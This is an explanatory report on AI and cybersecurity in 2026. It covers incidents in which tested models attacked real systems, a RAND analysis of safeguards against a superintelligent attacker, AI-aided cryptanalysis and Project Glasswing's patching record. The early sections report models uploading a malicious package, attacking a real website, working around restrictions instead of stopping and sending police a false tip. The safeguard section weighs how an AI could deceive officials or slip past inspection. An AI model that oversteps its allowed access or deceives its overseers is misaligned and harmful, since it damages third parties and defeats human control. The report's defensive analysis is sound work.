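Anthropic's models also attacked real systems, without having to escape their test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, all in tests by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library that Python programmers use. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

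The false instruction does not fully explain this behavior. In a follow-up study, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. However, the models never strayed from their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that blocks a model's action and then alerts a person if the model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly finds itself online.

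OpenAI's models were in a similar incident on July 29, during a hacking exercise run by Irregular. CyberScoop reports that a configuration error gave them internet access, and they exploited a real website as if it were part of the exercise. Google's and Meta's models also reached real systems during security tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) says that in most of these cases the models used basic means, such as exposed passwords or keys. The incidents are better evidence of weak security at the targets and careless testing than of exceptional skill by the models.

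Some unwanted actions involve no hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes things Claude did on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Hardening would not have prevented this, since the police want the public to send tips.

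### The Australian health portal

While reviewing its records after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found an earlier incident. On June 18, one of its models was researching the cost of public health care in Australia and reached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The portal offers summary figures to the public. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the government said in September that the model had hacked the portal and also opened non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese added that the model had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that OpenAI's account mentions only summary statistics and internal file names. Both OpenAI and the government say there is no evidence that the model reached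 patients' records.

Researchers soon questioned whether the model had hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived copies of the site suggest its own code directed visitors to an entry point that required no login. If so, the model may simply have followed that code.

A few days later, ministers released the email in which OpenAI had notified the agency that runs the portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Guardian*, relays the email's main point, that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions without an account or password. This casts doubt on the most innocent explanation, that the model only read files the site had left open. The server could also have been badly configured and required no password from anyone. The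 model's activity logs might settle which explanation is right, but neither side had released them when the doubts arose.

The Australians did not dispute that their government learned of the activity only because OpenAI told it. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August and reported it on September 10, 84 days after the event, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency informed Australia's signals intelligence service five days later. Hugging Face, by contrast, had caught its intruder within days.

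### Attacks on ordinary organizations

Many organizations are much less secure than Zero Energy, so criminals do not need a model that can beat it. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining hacking software made for authorized security tests with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already get.

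Three weeks earlier, officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both observations can be true if attackers are mostly using AI against old weaknesses. This gives ordinary companies less time to correct a lapse. An unpatched server that once went unnoticed for a year may now face an automated attack within weeks.

The same technology helps defenders, as it did at Hugging Face. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do, and that attacks would probably grow as a result. One likely reason is that mistakes do defenders more harm. An attacker whose AI makes an error can try again if the attack fails, but a defender's AI that wrongly disconnects a hospital server has harmed the hospital it was meant to protect.

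NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. After the Zero Energy results, the agency said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organization.

### Classified systems and Senator Warner's remark

The best-known claim about AI and well-defended state networks is secondhand. At a hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described what he said he had heard from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* traces the wider attention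 to *The Economist*, which printed the remark.

Social media users then shared it without its context, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Warner had been arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before release. Anthropic had given Mythos to the NSA, among other organizations, so the agency could try the model on its own systems.

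Officials later denied that Mythos had used flaws to gain access to the classified systems, as "broke into" suggests. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, citing the Associated Press, reports that Mythos found flaws in nearly all the systems within hours during a controlled exercise, but did not exploit them. That is still alarming, since each flaw might be a way in.

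We do not know how serious the flaws were, or whether the testers placed Mythos inside the networks, because these details are not public. Mythos's starting point matters because classified networks are usually air-gapped, so an outside attacker would first have to find a way across the gap. The number of systems is also unclear. Warner spoke of almost all classified systems, whereas IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* describes nearly every system the model was tested on, which could be a handful.

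No public evidence shows an AI breaking into a well-defended classified network from outside while its defenders were at work. Governments would have good reason to keep such a break-in secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weakly reassuring. Mythos Preview completed the institute's easiest corporate range in three of ten attempts that April. The models that solved Zero Energy are considerably stronger, and the results of any tests on classified networks since then are not public.

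## Which safeguards could hold against a very capable AI?

Many security measures work because attackers run out of time or skill. They offer less protection against a model that can get through a hardened practice network overnight, and even less against its successors. In a report for RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater looked for safeguards that do not depend on the attacker's shortcomings. They hypothesize that even a superintelligence must work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can build defenses on those limits. They offer this as an idea to formalize and test, and do not claim that a perfect defense is possible.

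### Limits that apply to any attacker

Ciphers illustrate the limit on computation. A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a string of random bits (ones and zeros). A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or roughly 10⁷⁷. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Even if a conventional computer at room temperature used only the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a single bit on each key, the search would take the Sun's entire output for more than 10²² years. A large quantum computer could cut the search to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far out of reach.

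These figures assume an attacker who tries every key. A clever attacker looks for a mathematical shortcut instead, and for nearly every cipher in daily use, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists.

Information theory gives a firmer limit, because no amount of intelligence can extract a secret from an intercepted message that contains no information about it. Physics also limits what an AI can do from a distance. A command has to travel through a wire, radio link or person to reach the motor that turns a valve, and a defender can remove or guard those routes.

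### Four layers of a secure system

Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe a secure system in terms that security engineers already use: primitives, protocols, practices and threat models. These terms can be applied, for example, to a power company's control room ordering a substation to disconnect a line.

*Primitives* are the basic building blocks, which come from mathematics or physics, such as a digital signature that proves an order came from the control room. A *protocol* is a set of rules for combining primitives. For example, a substation might have to check the signature, then check that the order is new and not a recording of an earlier one, and only then act. *Practices* add the real-world constraints that keep a protocol usable, such as where staff keep the signing key and what they do if it stops working. The *threat model* is a precise statement of what the attacker can do. For example,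 the attacker might be able to read everything on the line and send false orders, but not enter the control room.

An attacker needs a weakness in only one of these layers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had earlier found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data. In those cases the mathematics was sound, but programmers had made mistakes in implementing it.

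Threat models are the hardest layer to get right for a superintelligence, because nobody can list the abilities of an attacker more intelligent than any person. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore start with a modestly capable attacker, make it stronger in steps, and ask at each step what protections the defenders could add.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Their example has two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI named AIvan is trying to intercept.

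At first AIvan can break into computers and find the keys stored there, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. They then add Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, so AIvan can't pick up the faint signals electronic equipment gives off.

A stronger AIvan might be able to break the cipher itself, perhaps with a quantum computer. Alice and Bob therefore adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist such machines. In the most extreme version, AIvan can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob can no longer trust any cipher that depends on a calculation being difficult. They fall back on a one-time pad, an old method that uses a random key as long as the message.

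Each defense adds to the earlier ones and makes AIvan spend more time, computing power or energy. But the example is narrow. Alice and Bob already trust each other and have one secret to keep, whereas a power grid exchanges messages all day among thousands of devices, and its operators worry more about false commands than about eavesdropping.

### Why nobody can break a one-time pad

To use a one-time pad, Alice combines her message M with a key K to get the scrambled text C:

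C = M XOR K

XOR compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, the scrambled text is 1101. Bob XORs the scrambled text with his copy of the key to get 1011 back.

AIvan sees only 1101. The message could have been 0000, with the key 1101, or 1111, with the key 0010. Each of the 16 possible messages matches exactly one key, so trying every key would only produce a list of all 16 messages. Alice was equally likely to have picked any key, so AIvan can't use the scrambled text to judge which message is more likely. In symbols, P(M | C) = P(M), which is the definition of perfect secrecy.

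The proof requires a key that is truly random, at least as long as the message, secret, and never reused. If Alice uses one key for two messages, AIvan can XOR the two scrambled texts. The key cancels out, leaving M₁ XOR M₂, from which a codebreaker can often work out both messages. In the 1940s Soviet agencies issued some pad pages twice, which let American codebreakers read part of their traffic.

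Even a perfect pad doesn't hide the length of a message or the fact that Alice sent one, and it doesn't prevent tampering. If AIvan knows which bits of a payment order hold the amount, it can change the amount by flipping them, without being able to read it. Alice can add a check code that exposes tampering with equally strong guarantees, but this uses up more key.

The main obstacle is delivering the key. To protect a gigabyte of messages, someone has to carry a gigabyte of random bits to the recipient and keep them safe at both ends. A government can do this for a few short, vital orders, but a bank can't do it for every customer. Nearly everyone therefore relies on ciphers whose security depends on certain calculations being difficult.

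### What AI found in cryptography in 2026

Those ciphers are of two kinds. With a symmetric cipher, such as the widely used Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), both sides hold the same short key. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a key over a public channel, or check each other's signatures. It relies on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse without knowing a secret.

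*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, argues that symmetric ciphers should hold up better against AI than public-key schemes. Designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers messy and hard to untangle. Public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure, and people have found only a handful that work. Too few researchers have studied even the old schemes to be sure that no good attack remains undiscovered.

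HAWK is a public-key signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency. Mythos Preview found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

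HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but they hadn't shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. Of the two AI agents that worked on the idea, the first rejected it too early and the second made it work. After exchanging messages, they agreed that the attack was sound.

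The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Breaking a key with a strength of *n* bits takes about 2ⁿ steps, so halving the bits reduces the work to its square root. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but make HAWK too inefficient to compete, and its designers withdrew it.

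In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. A person also reached similar results later in the same week as the AI. The designers did not regard the AI's result as a triumph of machine over human. The AI was less than a week ahead, but it allowed someone outside the specialty to do what specialists had been attempting.

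The same project also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES. The full cipher with a 128-bit key scrambles data in 10 rounds, and the attack works only on a version with 7, so full AES is unaffected. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones of its kind but still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations. The victim would also have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 40 million trillion trillion) messages chosen by the attacker.

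Factoring RSA-896 was a test of engineering. RSA is a public-key scheme that depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. RSA-896 is a challenge number 896 bits long. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published its two factors, which were found with Claude's help on September 19. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of some 1,100 GPUs working at once.

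The factoring of RSA-896 was the second factoring record in 16 days, after more than five years without one. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition set the first by factoring an 862-bit number, and accounts differ on how much AI contributed. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) credits the company's coding agent, while Scientific American reported that Lu seemingly used no AI.

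Both numbers are much smaller than the 2,048-bit keys in ordinary use. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key in a symmetric cipher. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks such attacks, estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896 by the same method. At the efficiency of the September run, a million GPUs would need about a million years. Old 1,024-bit keys are more vulnerable. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make these keys easier to attack.

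The million-year estimate holds only if no better method exists. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses, and the companies urge everyone to switch to them. The affected schemes are therefore probably older public-key ones, such as RSA or the elliptic-curve methods that many websites use. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they are hurrying to replace the cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027, which they had expected to finish several years from now.

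In November Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the structured lattices that NIST's main post-quantum standards use. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, says that against the current standards the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. But the attack also implies that making these schemes larger adds less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects improvements to the attack and does not know whether they will ever threaten the standards in practice. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the work does not break lattice cryptography.

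For ordinary computers, however, Anthropic found no improved attack against any mainstream lattice scheme. Some of its results also strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. The panel still advises moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer would break the old systems far more easily than the new ones. Amazon, Apple and other large technology companies joined the NSA in urging a fast move, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026).

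For Alice and Bob, the weak point is therefore the step at which they adopt post-quantum algorithms. Breaking a good public-key scheme probably takes some minimum amount of work, but nobody knows how much, and AI has begun to find that some schemes take less than experts thought. Symmetric ciphers look much safer, and the proof that the one-time pad is secure still holds. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break them all, and building systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. This is a good way to protect a secret when no one can be sure which assumption will fail.

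### Air gaps, shielding and narrow links

Physical separation doesn't depend on unproved mathematics. An AI cannot send commands over a network to a system that isn't connected to one, and Faraday shielding blocks radio signals as well. But almost every separated system still needs software updates, spare parts and instructions, and somebody has to bring them in. An AI could therefore still attack the system, but it would need a carrier, such as a technician with an infected laptop.

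Where some connection is unavoidable, a defender can make it very slow. A link limited to 1 kilobit (1,000 bits) per second carries 10.8 megabytes a day. At that speed, a thief would need about 250 years to move a one-terabyte file, which might hold the weights of a large AI model, but only about a quarter of a second to move a 256-bit cryptographic key.

A slow link therefore protects large secrets but does almost nothing to protect short ones. It also does little to stop sabotage, because a command to open a circuit breaker might be 20 bytes long and would arrive in less than a fifth of a second at the same speed. To prevent sabotage, the defender needs equipment that lets data flow only outward, or a person who checks each command.

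### Can several people resist one deception?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as "side channels", routes by which an attacker can bypass a security protocol. An AI that can't break a cipher may be able to talk someone into handing over the key. The researchers argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that each attempt might give the attacker away. They suggest making persuasion harder by dividing secrets among several people and requiring several people to approve a dangerous action.

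A key can be divided among several officials so that none of them alone knows anything about it. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line on graph paper crosses the vertical axis, and each official receives a different point on the line. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one point reveals nothing, but any two points fix the line and therefore the key. The real method uses a finite set of numbers in place of graph paper. Replacing the line with a suitable curve raises the number of points needed to three or more. As with the one-time pad, the guarantee comes from information theory. If the scheme needs three points, an AI that has tricked two officials out of theirs still knows nothing about the key.

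Approval by several people has no such guarantee, because it depends on their judgment. Suppose, for illustration, that five officials must all approve an action and an AI has a 20% chance of deceiving each one. If the officials judge independently, the chance that it deceives all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, about one in 3,000. But if the AI can make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00032)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 27%.

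The officials may not judge independently. If all five read the same falsified screen, or trust the same forged message from a minister, they will tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one deception fools everyone. The risk from a single attempt is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032, or about 5%, which is more than 150 times the earlier figure. Adding five more officials who look at the same screen would barely reduce this risk. Having one official phone the plant and ask what the gauges read would help more.

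Requiring fewer approvals is more convenient but increases the risk of deception. An organization may let any three of the five officials approve an action, so that illness or travel does not block it. If each official independently has a 20% chance of being deceived, the chance that one attempt succeeds rises from 0.032% when all five must approve to 5.8% when any three can.

The RAND report claims that defenders can make its AI attacker, AIvan, vanishingly unlikely to succeed by requiring it to get past several officials. The arithmetic supports this only if the officials have separate sources of information and AIvan gets few attempts.

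### The objection that people have already beaten these safeguards

Critics of the RAND report reply that several of its safeguards have already failed against human attackers, so we should not expect those safeguards to stop a superintelligence. Their main example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant around 2009. It probably crossed the air gap around the plant's control system on infected USB drives. The critics add that shielding and cryptography fail as soon as an insider cooperates with the attacker.

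In role-played versions of the AI box, the person playing the AI often talked the guard into releasing it. A few games between people are weak evidence of how trained officials would respond to a real AI, but they show that a guard who knows about the danger can still give in.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that defenses will sometimes fail. They aim to make an attack expensive and slow, and to raise the chance that someone notices it in time to respond. Stuxnet shows both the value and the limits of this approach. The air gap forced the attackers to build an unusually elaborate weapon and find a way to get it carried inside, which is beyond most criminals. Security researchers eventually discovered it, but only after it had damaged the centrifuges.

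Detection can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success when the attacker needs many attempts. In the earlier example of five officials who judge independently, if each failed attempt has a 1% chance of being reported and a report ends the attack, the AI's chance of ever succeeding is about 3%, however long it is prepared to continue. If nobody notices the attempts, its chance is 27% over 1,000 attempts. Raising the chance of a report to 10% lowers the AI's chance of success to about 0.3%. This is a strong argument for teaching staff to report odd requests, even ones they have refused.

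It doesn't help when the first attempt works, so a deception that fools everybody is especially dangerous. It also works only if the defenders look in the right place. If they inspect one action in a thousand, an attack that takes five actions has a 99.5% chance of escaping inspection. They might also inspect the right action and not recognize it as harmful, especially if the AI has thought of a method that no person has. Defenders would probably need their own AI to search for such methods, and they would have to be able to trust it.

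Defenders cannot detect codebreaking, because an AI can record encrypted messages today and try to decrypt them on its own computers, where failed attempts set off no alarm. If it succeeds, switching to a better cipher protects only future messages. Making codebreaking slower and more expensive still helps if the secret loses its value before the attacker can read it. This is more likely for a troop movement, which may matter for a week, than for a weapon design, which may matter for decades.

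Delay is useful only if defenders can act before it ends. The RAND report says they must reassess their security repeatedly and thoroughly. Its critics point out that this could take years, and that AI might improve much faster. For example, experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack that a model found in 60 hours. That did no harm because nobody was using HAWK yet, but replacing a cipher already in millions of devices takes much longer than withdrawing a proposal.

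Vermeer and Heitzenrater's answer is therefore most convincing for a small number of very valuable systems that need little contact with the outside world. A military command can deliver keys by hand and require several officers to independently approve an order it hopes never to give. The critics doubt that anyone could protect everything an AI might turn into a weapon this way, including power plants, food supplies and self-driving cars. A small water utility has only a few staff and adjusts its pumps throughout the day, so it cannot have five people approve every change.

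## Can essential services be repaired before attackers strike?

A company that runs its own software can often repair a flaw before most attackers can use it, but a small utility often can't because it may have to wait months for a planned shutdown to install the fix. Since April 2026, AI has made flaws much easier to find, but it has sped up repairs mainly at companies that fix their own code. Where repairs will come too late, operators need other protection, such as disconnecting controllers from the internet and keeping staff who can run the plant by hand.

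### From discovery to installation

A software flaw begins as a programmer's mistake and may go unnoticed for years. A well-meaning finder reports it privately to the company that makes the software. Open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, is often maintained by volunteers, who receive the report instead. The company or maintainers check that the flaw is real, write a fix (a patch), test that it breaks nothing else, and release it, usually with a public notice and an identifying number called a CVE. Each machine keeps the flaw until its owner installs the patch.

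Before a patch is released, attackers have to discover the flaw or learn of it from a leak. Afterward, they can locate it by comparing the old and new versions of the software, so owners who are slow to install the patch are in more danger than before. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, puts the usual lag between release and installation at weeks to months.

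People who find a software flaw traditionally give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish it, which puts pressure on makers who would otherwise ignore the flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that, from January 2027, the company will give makers 30 days for flaws rated high or critical and 45 days for the rest. The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that a second person was unlikely to find the same flaw within three months. Anthropic increasingly sees flaws being found twice, because other models can probably find the same flaws as the first.

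Anthropic will also wait only 30 days after a patch appears, instead of 45, before it publishes the full technical details. This gives attackers more time to use the details against operators that install patches slowly. If a plant takes 180 days to install a patch, attackers will have the details for 150 of those days instead of 135. Anthropic says it will agree to longer timetables for fixing software that is hard to update, including in critical infrastructure.

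### The defender's margin

A simple sum shows who can win this race. Count the days from the moment defenders get a new model that is good at finding flaws:

margin = A − (D + F + I)

The defenders' margin is A − (D + F + I), where A is the time until attackers have a comparable model, and D, F and I are the times defenders need to discover a flaw, fix it and install the fix. If the margin is positive, defenders install the fix before attackers can use such a model to find the flaw.

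150 days is a reasonable figure for A, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. 30 days is plausible for D, because most of the first companies to receive Mythos Preview each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports those results, along with an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by the model. That average is probably too low, because the project was only about six weeks old and any flaw that took longer to patch could not yet be counted.

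Installation times vary far more. A cloud service's owner controls its computers, so two days is a fair assumption. Three months is more realistic for an ordinary company. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited flaws typically take that long to patch, according to the credit-rating firm Moody's. The figures for the water utility are purely illustrative. They assume that the maker of its pump controllers takes the full 90 days traditionally allowed, and that the utility then waits six months for a shutdown.

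| Days | Cloud service | Ordinary company | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until attackers catch up (A) | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Discovering the flaw (D) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fixing it (F) | 14 | 14 | 90 |
| Installing the fix (I) | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| **Margin** | **104** | **16** | **−150** |

The cloud service finishes its repairs more than three months before attackers catch up, and the ordinary company finishes about two weeks before. The company would finish too late if attackers caught up in four months instead of five. The utility finishes five months too late. Even if AI could find every flaw and write a fix instantly, the utility would still be 30 days late, because installation alone takes longer than attackers need to catch up.

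A negative margin means that an attack is possible, though most flaws are never attacked. The margin also covers only the flaws that defenders find, so a positive one can be misleading.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public and would give it to about 50 organizations to secure their software. The 11 founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to Just Security, Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic chose organizations whose failure would do the most harm. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than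 100 million people.

In about the first month, Anthropic and the original partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, then set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

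In the first weeks, 1,129 of the 1,596 reports went to maintainers unchecked, at their request. For the rest, a reviewer at Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, rates its severity again, looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers. By May 22, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 candidate flaws that the model rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

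Far fewer flaws have been patched than found. Anthropic publishes an overall tally and a ledger of individual flaws, and the two don't match. The table covers the open-source work and combines figures from Anthropic, the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), Garrity, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

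| | May 22 | Early September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by the overall tally | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, cited the ledger's 217 fixes when it called the results a "staggering failure". The overall tally of 629 is probably more accurate, because the ledger gets only occasional bulk updates, but it is still only about 12% of the flaws reported. Between September and November, reports more than doubled while patches rose by about half. Some of the gap is due to delay, since maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest reports.

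VulnCheck also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them, so it doubts that the flaws are much use to attackers. Just Security gives the historical rate as 5% to 6% of discovered flaws. But the rate would also be low if owners had patched the flaws before attackers could strike, which is the purpose of the project. Attackers have also had less time to exploit flaws published this year.

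In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier made a different complaint about the May report, objecting that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but the secrecy makes its claims hard to test. In October, Anthropic (2026) itself wrote that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

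### Does AI speed up fixing as much as finding?

Organizations come closest to repairing flaws before attackers strike when the code is their own. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before, and a release from one partner, Palo Alto Networks, contained over five times the usual number of patches. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes.

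In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organizations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Because companies usually announce a flaw in their own product when they release its patch, much of the increase probably reflects faster repair as well as faster discovery.

Volunteer projects have not kept up, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Checking the findings also takes people. By October 8, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The company then introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects and sends maintainers unreviewed findings.

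This gets reports out sooner but leaves maintainers to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he published, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as low in severity and had yet to decide on nine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives a much higher valid rate, 94.2%, for findings that had been through outside review. cURL is only one project, but the contrast suggests that human review was removing a lot of bad reports. The rates may also differ because a reviewer can confirm that a bug exists without deciding, as a maintainer must, whether an attacker could reach it.

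A model can search a thousand projects at once, but each patch needs someone who knows the program's purpose and who depends on it. AI can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners use it to do so. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cautions that the best results still come from pilots and controlled settings. It also cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new flaws in more than 10% of cases. Patching in a hurry could therefore create new vulnerabilities.

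None of this helps much with installation, which takes up most of the utility's time in the example.

### Giving defenders the model first

Project Glasswing is an example of differential access, which gives defenders a head start on attackers. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its program for vetted security professionals and created three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026).

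The policy suits hacking unusually well, because finding a way into a program also reveals what needs repairing. Just Security warns that other dangerous abilities may need a different response. Access is also hard to restrict. At least one unauthorized group got into Mythos through an Anthropic vendor within weeks of the announcement.

Critics object that the policy favors large firms. Most schools, hospitals and utilities can't afford advanced defenses, and some run old systems that have no patches. Just Security expects many of them to move to cloud services run by the few companies with early access. This would probably make them more secure, but more of the world would then depend on those companies.

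Early access for large firms protects smaller ones indirectly. A water utility doesn't write the software in its pump controllers, so it would gain little from scanning the code itself, even if it were allowed to. It gains more when the manufacturer scans the code and issues a patch. But somebody has to install that patch, and the utility may have nobody to do it.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic's newer Critical Infrastructure Defense Program pairs its models and engineers with 11 companies, including Dragos and Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers. Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers to learn what works, and concedes that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". The United States alone has some 50,000 water systems, so a program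 that sends engineers to sites will take a long time to reach most of them.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

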